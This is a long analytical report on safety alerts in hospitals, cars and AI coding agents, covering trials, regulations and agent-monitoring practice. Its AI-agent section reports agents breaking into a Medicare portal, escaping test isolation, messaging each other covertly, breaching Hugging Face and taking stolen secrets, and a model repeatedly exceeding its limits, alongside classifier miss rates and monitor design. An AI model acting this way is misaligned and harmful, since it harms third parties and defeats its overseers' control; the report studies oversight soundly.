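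*A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* describes an earlier trial by Wilson's team in which the software paged a doctor and a pharmacist about 1,201 patients, while another 1,192 received standard care. The odds of death were 1.16 times as high with the alert, which slightly supports the idea of harm, but the interval ran from 0.81 to 1.68, so the trial shows neither harm nor benefit.

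*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the kidney injury but also with more dialysis, and they were not associated with fewer deaths.

### Sepsis alerts: the SCREEN trial

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. An international guideline strongly recommends that hospitals screen for it, but *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025), a review of randomised studies, begins by calling the effect on deaths uncertain. The largest trial, SCREEN, was published after the review's search ended. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports this trial, which tested an alert at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia.

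The alert went off if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. According to the trial's *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the researchers divided 45 wards into nine groups and started with the alert masked on all of them, so the software logged its detections but staff could not see them. In this stepped-wedge design, a randomly chosen group of wards switched to visible alerts about every two months until all had them.

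A visible alert went to the patient's nurse and physician. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they had been trained in what to do, and had to acknowledge the alert and document their response.

Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 admissions. On wards with visible alerts, 3.2 percent of patients died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1 percent on wards with masked alerts. After adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15 percent lower with visible alerts (relative risk 0.85, interval 0.77 to 0.93).

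The adjustment matters so much because most masked periods came early in the trial and most visible ones came later, during the COVID-19 pandemic. On admission, 11.8 percent of patients in the visible group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2 percent in the masked group. An unadjusted comparison is therefore biased against the alert. The adjusted result implies that about 3.7 percent of the visible group would have died without the alert. That figure is plausible, but nobody observed it, and a different model of the pandemic's effect could change it.

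Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the journal for stressing the relative reduction in mortality without discussing how small the absolute reduction was. It also points out that the trial counted only deaths in hospital. Patients on wards with visible alerts went home slightly sooner, so a few of their deaths may have happened after discharge and not been counted.

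The alert also seems to have caused harm. When the alert was visible, the odds of an emergency call for a cardiac arrest or similar collapse were 24 percent higher (interval 2 to 50 percent). The odds of starting dialysis or a similar treatment were 20 percent higher (11 to 31 percent), and the odds of a *C. difficile* infection, which often follows antibiotics, were 30 percent higher (3 to 65 percent). Staff gave fluids within 12 hours to 14.4 percent of patients with a visible alert and 6.8 percent of those with a masked one. The additional treatment probably contributed to both the benefit and the harm.

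### Nurses who filter the alerts

In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), Escobar, Liu and colleagues studied a system that hid its alerts from bedside staff. The health care company Kaiser Permanente piloted the system at two hospitals, then introduced it at 19 others in northern California between August 2016 and February 2019.

Every hour, the software estimated each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. If the risk reached 8 percent, it alerted a specially trained nurse working remotely. The remote nurse read the patient's record and then contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the physician. The rapid-response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients.

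About 92 in 100 patients at the alert threshold would not deteriorate within 12 hours. Their alerts would be false alarms, but the remote nurse could check each one before it reached a busy ward nurse. The software produced about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Keeping alerts this rare meant that it caught only 49 percent of deteriorations.

Among patients who reached the alert threshold, 15.8 percent died within 30 days at hospitals using the system, compared with 20.4 percent at hospitals not yet using it. The adjusted relative risk was 0.84, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.90, based on 15,487 hospital stays with the system and 28,462 without.

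This is the most encouraging result of the three, but it comes from the weakest design. The company randomized the order of only the first three hospitals. The researchers calculated the comparison group's alerts afterwards from stored records. They could not find consistent changes in treatment that would explain why fewer patients died, and they could not rule out a general change in the hospitals' culture.

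Patients who never reached the threshold died about as often as before, which is some evidence against a general improvement. But studies of kidney alerts give reason for caution. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten non-randomised studies found better patient outcomes, while the randomised trials were much less favourable.

### Why the results differ

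The three systems detected different conditions, but the larger differences are in what happened after a detection.

| | Kidney-injury alert | SCREEN | Kaiser Permanente |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received it | Anyone able to order treatment who opened the record | The patient's nurse and physician | A remote nurse, then a rapid-response nurse |
| Expected response | Optional tests | Acknowledge, assess, then test or treat | Structured assessment, then a call to the physician |
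| Staff kept free to respond | No | No | Yes |
| Deaths | No difference overall | 15% lower risk after adjustment, no crude difference | 16% lower risk after adjustment |

The kidney alert was nearly always correct, so false alarms do not explain why it failed. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have kidney injury, because of laboratory errors. But the alert was often of little use. Staff recorded the diagnosis for 63 percent of patients without any alert, and those who learned something new from the pop-up got no specific advice on treatment. Wilson and colleagues had left treatments out of the suggested orders to keep the risk low, which may also have removed much of the possible benefit.

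Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) next tested an alert that suggested a particular action, in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*. They chose patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that might make it worse. According to Bulanov's summary, the alert prompted doctors to consider stopping those drugs, and 5,060 patients took part. Zoler, in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reports that doctors stopped the drugs significantly more often and that one subgroup of patients did better. This is the best evidence that an alert should name an action, although a benefit in one subgroup is weaker evidence than a benefit in the whole trial.

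Having someone available to respond probably helps too, but is not sufficient. Escobar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which Kollef and colleagues sent deterioration alerts to a rapid-response team for some patients and withheld them for others. Patients whose alerts were sent left hospital sooner but were no less likely to die. That trial was much smaller, so it could have missed a modest effect on deaths.

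Busy staff can ignore alerts sent straight to them. In another study cited by Escobar and colleagues, a hospital automated a common early-warning score, and nurses on the wards largely ignored it. Stanford Hospital tried to prevent this by sending its alert to both the nurse and the physician, with instructions to meet and go through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that the hospital chose a threshold at which a validation study had put precision at 20 percent, so four in five alerts would be false. That many false alerts are easier to handle when two people go through a checklist together than when one person responds to a pop-up alone.

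### The ethics of hiding a detection

In the kidney trial, the software identified a dangerous condition in 2,971 people and did not alert their doctors. None of the patients had agreed to this. Wilson explains why in *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (The BMJ, 2021). An ethics board can waive consent if a study poses minimal risk, does not infringe patients' rights or welfare, and would not be feasible with consent. Getting consent was not feasible in this trial because the researchers would have had to tell patients that they had kidney injury and then ask them not to tell their doctors.

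The argument for masking is that nobody knows whether an unproven alert does more good than harm, so patients in the silent group lose nothing of known value. The deaths at the two smaller hospitals support this argument, because if the alert caused them, the silent group was better off. Wilson notes that, oddly, a hospital can switch on an alert for every patient with no real oversight, yet might not be allowed to test it on half of them.

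The opposing view is that a developer who knows of a grave threat to a particular person owes them a warning. *Transforming sepsis management* raises this problem for trials of silent AI systems, which may withhold information that doctors could have acted on. It says this complicates both informed consent and equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty about which group is better off. Even when it is unclear whether the average patient benefits from the alerts, a patient with extreme readings may still be owed a warning.

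The strength of this duty depends partly on whether the developer knows of the threat in time. In the kidney trial, the researchers did not know which patients were in which group until enrolment ended, and nobody who could help was watching the silent alerts. A developer can't warn anyone about a log entry that no person has read. But this excuse has limits, because the developer also decides whether anyone reads the log. Choosing not to read it is much harder to defend if silent testing has already shown that the detector is usually right about something deadly.

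It also matters whether the person could get the information elsewhere. Any doctor could read the creatinine results in the patient's record, so masking the alert withheld only a prompt. McGee, the driver in Key Largo, could in principle have seen the Tahoe through the windscreen, but he had no access to the software's finding. The couple beside the Tahoe, unlike patients in a trial, had no ethics board acting for them.

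The need to learn an alert's value justifies hiding it only while the developer is studying that value. SCREEN had a planned comparison and a date by which every ward would have the alert. Tesla's defence in the Key Largo case included no false-alarm rate from its shadow mode. A company that logs detections for years without using them to decide whether people should get an alert can't justify hiding the alert on the same grounds as a trial.

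### Stopping rules and other compromises

One compromise is to let an outside board end a trial early. The kidney trial had such a board, with a guideline to stop if the evidence of harm reached a p-value of 0.005. If the alert made no difference, a gap large enough to reach that threshold would occur by chance only once in 200 trials. By the end, the p-value for the extra deaths at the two smaller hospitals was 0.003. But the formal halfway check came before those hospitals joined, and the board's analyses pooled all the hospitals.

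Checking each hospital separately would be safer but would also cause more needless stops. If a board tested six hospitals four times each at the same threshold, and the tests were independent, it would have about an 11 percent chance of stopping at least one over a harmless alert. That seems acceptable when the possible harm is death. After the trial, Wilson and the ethics board developed a new procedure for such studies. *Researchers and IRBs reconsider minimal risk after trial results* reports that an outside board will decide at set points whether a study should continue.

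A trial could also alert doctors to the most extreme cases in the silent group. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 patients in that group, 950 with a 10 percent risk of dying and 50 with an 80 percent risk. If the software alerts a doctor about the 50, the researchers can still learn whether alerts help the other 950, but not whether they help the sickest patients, who may have the most to gain. This rule also assumes that an alert is good for the sickest patients, which the kidney trial gives some reason to doubt. The rule is most defensible when an effective treatment exists and a delay would clearly be fatal.

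Sending extreme cases to a clinician who is not treating the patient would reduce the risk of a hasty response. Kaiser Permanente already sends every alert to remote nurses. But these nurses are expensive, and Escobar and colleagues doubt that hospitals without a large network to share the cost could afford them.

### From hours to seconds

The hospital systems gave staff hours to respond, which limits what carmakers can learn from them. A remote nurse who takes ten minutes to review a record uses about 1.4 percent of a 12-hour warning. Uber's one-second check in Tempe used 83 percent of the 1.2 seconds left before impact. No human can filter collision warnings that quickly, so a car needs software to do it. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* proposes a similar filter for hospitals, a second model that hides the first one's weaker predictions from clinicians,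 but its results come from simulated decisions.

The harms of hospital alerts probably don't carry over to driving either. A sepsis alert can lead to days of unnecessary antibiotics, while a needless collision warning leads at worst to a bad swerve or a rear-end crash. A driver also needs less advice than a doctor, since the right response to a warning tone is usually to brake.

Alerts to drivers, like alerts to doctors, probably need to name an action. Like the doctors who already knew about the kidney injury, the Volvo employees who hit the rubbish bag had seen the problem and needed to know what to do. The hospital results also apply fairly directly to slower dangers, such as a test driver who is often distracted, because the employer has hours or days to respond.

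Carmakers could also use this trial design, showing a new alert in half their cars and logging it silently in the rest. It would be wrong, though, to hide a collision warning that already prevents crashes. If one car in 100 runs into another from behind each year and the new alert prevents 16 percent of those crashes, a company would need about 56,000 cars in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect within a year. Tesla said it had several times that many cars running in shadow mode. It could have used them to test its claim that drivers would stop heeding warnings about objects outside their lane.

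## AI agents: prompts to the user, alerts to reviewers, and logs read later

AI agents that write code and operate computers can work for hours on a person's behalf, changing files, running commands and using websites. One wrong step can delete a database or publish private code. But unlike a car moving at 45 mph, an agent can usually stop before a risky step and wait for an answer.

### Who learns of a risky step, and how soon

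The developer can have software block the step, ask the user for permission, alert a reviewer at the company, or only log what happened. The table shows how Anthropic and OpenAI use these options.

| Response | Who learns of the step | How soon | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | The user, if the agent asks for help or the blocks pile up | Before the step | The step does not happen |
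| Permission prompt | The user | Before the step | The agent waits |
| Pause with an alert | The user | During a suspicious series of steps | The session stays paused |
| Alert to a reviewer | The company's security and research staff | OpenAI's goal is 30 minutes | The agent carries on, though OpenAI is working on an automatic stop |
| Log only | Whoever reads it | Days to months later | Nothing changes |

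A permission prompt appears when a step belongs to a category, such as running a command. It is not quite an alert, because no detector has found a threat, and the user can't learn from it how dangerous the particular command is. The user also judges one step at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the whole series of steps, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something the user would have refused.

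### How often users approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Anthropic thinks many users approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone can't show this. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of requests. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, but people may reject a plan because they want something else built.

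Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a nuisance. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Car owners similarly switch off lane departure warnings.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often. Blockchain News reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent by the time they had completed 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5 to 9 percent of turns.

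Experienced users may have switched from approving steps to watching the agent's work, but the rise in interruptions doesn't prove that they pay closer attention. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse a prompt instead. Anthropic also concedes, in a passage reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may have changed the default because they preferred more independence.

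### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested users' attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the results with those of auto mode, in which a classifier, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. The four outcomes below are inferred from the published totals.

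| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 percent. Together they would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The share the testers caught fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the cry wolf effect, although the earlier prompts were routine questions rather than false alarms.

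The gap is too large to dismiss, but Anthropic ran the study and sells the product. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a bad command could not destroy their own work, and probably took less care than they would at their own jobs. The results also leave out how many harmless commands each side rejected, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

A more important limit for alert design is that the dangerous command arrived in the same kind of prompt as all the others. The experiment shows that people overlook a danger in a long run of similar prompts, but it did not test what they would do if the classifier had flagged the command and the prompt had given the reason.

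Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4 percent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the rates depend on which sessions the pipeline flags.

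### Replacing prompts with a classifier

Auto mode lets routine steps, such as reading files, run without review. A classifier checks the rest in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage re-examines whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user authorised.

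| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions but also misses more. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Asking the user would suit these cases well, because the user knows what the request was meant to allow.

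Auto mode mostly avoids such questions. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide. If no user is present, the session ends. A false alarm therefore usually leads to a single retry, which is why Anthropic can tolerate 40 false alarms in 10,000 actions.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. The company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. In an earlier article, it conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

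### The Medicare portal: 83 days from breach to warning

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

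| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
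| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI's security team later found the breach by reviewing stored runs, so the company had a record of it from the beginning. The published timeline contains no alert in June. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", too many for anyone to browse, so the record was of no use to Australia until OpenAI searched for this kind of behaviour.

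The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because by then people at OpenAI knew. The company may have been checking the finding or working through other cases, but the timeline doesn't explain the delay. OpenAI then wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public. The message sat there for almost 36 hours, so a phone call to the agency would have been faster.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Even if that is right, the delay was risky, because the weakness was still there in September and other attackers could have used it in the meantime.

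### Hugging Face: alerts that did not stop the agents

Alerts reached people at OpenAI two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had turned some safeguards off for the tests and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. They got out, and between 11 and 13 July 2026 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes three chances to intervene before the break-in, and an alert that came six days after it:

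- In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to one of the attack tests, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, a second alert followed the failure of a shared server. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July.
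- On 19 July, a third alert led to an investigation. The next day, OpenAI connected its agents to an attack that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July, and informed the company.

Unlike in Tempe, where the software withheld the alert, the alerts here worked but people misjudged them. The first people to respond were looking at a test of attack skills, in which some hostile activity was normal, so they had a ready harmless explanation. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them.

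The third alert also did not stop anything by itself. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to shut down the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and keys, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's machines. If the alert had also paused the tests, the agents could not have done either.

Most of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. The company commissioned an outside analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. All three alerts fall outside those dates.

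### What OpenAI changed, and what it has measured

Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the coding agents its staff used, and paid less attention to agents in training and tests. It has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload where a model has access to tools. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* adds that the new system checks the model's output token by token and escalates concerns.

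OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor finds something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both targets are met, an agent could run for about an hour after the monitor finds a problem, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July.

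Those are targets, and the report does not give the number of alerts, the actual response times or the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal for the rule on pausing. The rule would disrupt little work at one page a week, but at 20 a day staff would be under pressure to dismiss alerts after a glance, and the rule would no longer protect anyone.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company made the assessment after it knew what to look for. Nobody stopped the test in response to the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach. The new duty to pause is therefore probably more valuable than paging the team earlier.

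The evidence for the monitor that pauses a session and alerts its user is similar. OpenAI built the monitor after an internal model, designed to work alone for long periods, repeatedly exceeded its limits. The company replayed a small set of those sessions with the new safeguards. It says the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones, but it gives no counts. It also says it has been reducing unnecessary interruptions, but doesn't say how many there were.

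Anthropic is more specific about its classifier, since the 0.4 percent false-alarm rate comes from its own employees' work. But that rate covers automatic blocks and doesn't measure how quickly a human reviewer at the company would respond to an alert.

### Pausing an agent and pausing a car

Waiting for a person is low-risk only if the agent is paused. The car in Tempe kept moving during the one-second wait, and the agents kept working during the investigation on 19 July.

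If the agent does pause, the calculation changes in favour of asking. Suppose a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and a justified one has a net benefit of 500 units. Pausing is then worthwhile if the probability of a threat is above 1/501, or about 0.2 percent. The car in the earlier example needed a probability of 2 percent to alert the driver but 20 percent to brake, because sudden braking is itself dangerous. With an agent, by contrast, a developer can often use one low threshold for both pausing and alerting the user.

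The objection that the alert comes too late also mostly doesn't apply, because a paused agent can wait ten minutes or all night. It still applies if the monitor detects the threat only after the damage, or if stopping halfway is itself harmful, as it can be when an agent is moving a live database. Pausing is also a problem for overnight work, because a false alarm at 11 p.m. may lose the user eight hours of progress.

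A bigger difficulty is that an engineer may supervise dozens of agents, while a driver supervises only one car. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the OpenAI agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. At that rate, someone running 20 such tasks would have to step in at least ten times, in addition to handling any safety alerts.

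Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each take 50 steps an hour, for a total of 10,000. At the rates Anthropic measured, the first stage of its classifier alone would wrongly flag 850 of those steps, and the two stages together would wrongly flag 40. A reviewer who needs two minutes per alert can handle only 30 an hour. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent would therefore produce more alerts than one person could review, so the developer has to send most blocked steps back to the agents and alert a person only to the worst cases.

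The user knows what they asked for and can quickly say whether they intended a deletion. A company reviewer with access to many sessions can notice that separate agents are exchanging messages, which the user of any one agent might never see. Doubts about permission should therefore go to the user, while signs of coordination between agents should go to a reviewer with the authority to stop all of them.

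## What the rules require to be announced and to be recorded

Some rules require a system to alert a person, and others require it to store data, but few connect the two. Under most of the rules below, a system may detect a threat without alerting anyone or recording the detection.

| Rule | Must the person be told? | What must be kept? | Would it capture a detection never shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
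| US braking standard (FMVSS 127) | Yes, of an imminent collision with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian | Nothing | No |
| UN Regulation 157 (Level 3) | Yes, when they have to take over | Times of takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres and similar events | Only if the car acted on it |
| UN Regulation 171 (partial automation) | Yes, when they stop paying attention | Carmakers' reports of safety-critical events | No |
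| US event data recorders (Part 563) | No | Speed, accelerator, brake and crash data | No |
| China's GB 44497 (Level 3 and above) | No | Data on the system, the driver and the surroundings | Probably in part |
| US crash-reporting order | No | A report to the regulator | Only if the company mentions it |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | They must be able to oversee the system | Automatic logs | Depends on what the developer logs |

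### When a US car must warn its driver

FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, requires a warning that is hard to miss. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the tone must pulse 6 to 12 times a second, at 15 to 30 decibels above cabin noise, and the car must turn down the radio. A red symbol must appear near the driver's line of sight. The system must work at speeds from 10 to 145 km/h (90 mph) for a vehicle ahead, but only up to 73 km/h (45.3 mph) for a pedestrian.

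The requirements set no minimum time between the warning and the braking. A car could comply by sounding the tone half a second before it brakes, although most drivers need at least a second to respond.

The cars in the earlier crashes are older than the standard, but applying it to them exposes several gaps.

| Crash | Would the standard require a warning? |
|---|---|
| Tempe, pedestrian, about 45 mph | Just within the speed limit for pedestrians, but a carmaker may let the system switch off while another system that interferes with it is running |
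| Key Largo, parked car and pedestrians, 62 mph | No. The Tahoe was outside the lane, and the car was too fast for the pedestrian rule |
| San Antonio and Philadelphia, stopped cars, 72 to 75 mph | Not in the tests, which waive the warning while adaptive cruise control is on |

The waiver for cruise control is the most troubling gap, because partial automation normally includes adaptive cruise control, and drivers who have handed over speed and steering are probably the most likely to be looking elsewhere. The waiver does not extend to pedestrians. The tests with a stopped vehicle are also run in daylight at no more than 100 km/h (62 mph), whereas both Fords were going faster than that, at night.

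### False activations and the off switch

Two tests check for false braking. In one, the car approaches a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart. In both tests the car travels at 80 km/h, and its automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking. The car may sound a warning in either test and still pass.

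This fits the theory of thresholds, since a false tone usually does less harm than a false stop. It also means the standard would not penalise a tone for a parked car outside the lane, which is the kind of warning Tesla said it had to avoid. Manufacturers still have a commercial reason to keep such tones rare.

Passing two tests is weak evidence that a car seldom brakes without cause. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes truck drivers' complaints that the shadow of an overpass or guardrails on a bend set off automatic braking. FMVSS 127 does not cover those heavy trucks, but neither test would reveal such a fault in a car.

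Carmakers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn automatic emergency braking off, except in police vehicles. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) reports that they asked the regulator to reconsider. They wanted a switch for racetracks, parades, off-road driving and roof racks that might interfere with the sensors. Volkswagen supplied data on more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where UN Regulation 152 allows drivers to switch the system off. Drivers had done so on fewer than 0.005 percent of over 12 million trips, or at most about 600.

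NHTSA replied that American roads and drivers differ from European ones. That is possible, but the figures agree with inspections of US cars, which found collision warning or automatic braking turned on in 93 percent of them. A better argument against the switch is that hardly anyone in Volkswagen's data seemed to need it.

The standard also requires the braking system to show the driver a warning light if it detects a fault or reduces its own performance below the required level. This is close to the on-screen notice suggested earlier for Ford and Tesla. Carmakers objected that the standard does not define a malfunction. NHTSA answered that each manufacturer knows best what can go wrong with its own design, and that a laboratory can test the light by, for example, disconnecting the system's power.

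Such a light would have shown Tesla's drivers in October 2021 that automatic braking was off. The requirement covers only the emergency braking system, so the light would not have warned Ford's drivers that their cruise control ignored stationary cars at high speed.

### A proposed delay to 2031

Most new cars must meet the standard from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). In early December this was still a proposal, and the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts a final rule. The headline of FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* nevertheless presents the change as final, as does Land Line.

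NHTSA's tests of 2025 models found that current systems struggle at high speed and in low light. The agency fears that manufacturers will be unable to certify some cars and therefore unable to sell them. Safety groups call the delay unnecessary. When it adopted the standard, NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). The carmakers' association has challenged the standard in court, but the case has been on hold since February 2025.

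The reasons for the delay mostly concern braking. A car that detects a pedestrian too late to stop can still sound a tone, so NHTSA could keep the 2029 date for the warning and the fault light. The gain would be modest because nearly all new cars already have some form of collision warning. FenderBender reports that the proposal would also add a procedure for checking that a car detects a malfunction and alerts the driver.

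### Takeover requests under the UN regulations

Japan, European countries and many others apply vehicle regulations that governments negotiate at the United Nations. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Under this regulation, the driver must be able to see a takeover request, or "transition demand", and also hear or feel it. The car must make the request more insistent within four seconds.

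If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request started before it begins. At 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres in that time. The wait is not required if the car or the system has a severe failure.

When a collision is imminent, ten seconds is too long to wait, so Regulation 157 requires the car to brake or steer by itself. The driver need only be given a visual signal. The regulation therefore reserves the alert for situations in which a person has time to act on it. A design like Uber's, which withheld braking in an emergency so that a human could step in, would not comply.

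Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers partial automation. Its main alerts concern the driver's engagement, which the car must monitor, escalating its requests if the driver disengages. As happened in San Antonio, a driver can silence such an alert without noticing the danger ahead. The regulation does not require the car to announce every object that its software has detected and filtered out.

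### What US crash recorders store

An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data when a car crashes. In the United States, carmakers do not have to install one, but any they do install must comply with Part 563 of the federal vehicle rules. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025) estimates that 99.5 percent of model year 2021 light vehicles had a compliant recorder.

At present, the recorder must store the car's speed, the position of the accelerator and whether the brake was on for the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* extended this to 20 seconds with ten readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed the change, so a quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars must comply from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031.

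In a study that Congress ordered, about 35 percent of the drivers who braked did so outside the five-second recording window. Recording twenty seconds would cover the period investigators need in about 90 percent of the crashes studied.

But the recorder will still not store what the car's software detected. NHTSA confirms that carmakers need not record even the status of collision warning or automatic braking, though some do so voluntarily. In Key Largo, a compliant recorder could have shown that McGee was pressing the accelerator, but not that the software had detected the Tahoe. A recorder also stores data only if the impact is strong enough or a restraint such as an airbag deploys. A car that hits a pedestrian may hardly slow down, so the recorder may store nothing after some fatal failures to warn.

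### Cost, privacy, liability and trade secrets

Carmakers objected to the longer recordings mainly because of the cost. Their association estimated $231 million for the first year, while NHTSA estimated $13 million to $34 million a year, or about $1 to $2 per car with about 15 million new cars a year. The industry's estimate was higher largely because it included redesigning and testing existing models. The cost of changing those models is a fair reason to phase in the longer recordings, but a poor reason to reject them altogether.

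The extra data take up only about 1.3 kilobytes per crash. A record of detections would need more, but not necessarily much more. Storing 20 bytes about one object, such as its type, distance and predicted path, ten times a second for 20 seconds would take 4 kilobytes. NHTSA says many manufacturers already use memory chips that hold up to 96 kilobytes. Video would take far more space. The recorder must also finish writing when the crash cuts the car's power. A power loss may have prevented the San Antonio module from storing its data.

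Because recorders are optional, the industry has unusual leverage. SAE's committee on recorders warned that manufacturers might disable them to avoid the new requirements, and NHTSA cited the risk of losing the data when it proposed the delay. Congress could remove that leverage by requiring recorders.

SAE's committee also raised privacy concerns. It sees recorders as tools for reconstructing crashes, not for monitoring drivers, and argued that 20 seconds of data would include behaviour unrelated to the crash. NHTSA replied that the recorder does not identify anyone and overwrites its data unless there is a crash, and that under a 2015 law the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Others can generally retrieve it only with the owner's consent, under a court order, or for anonymous safety research.

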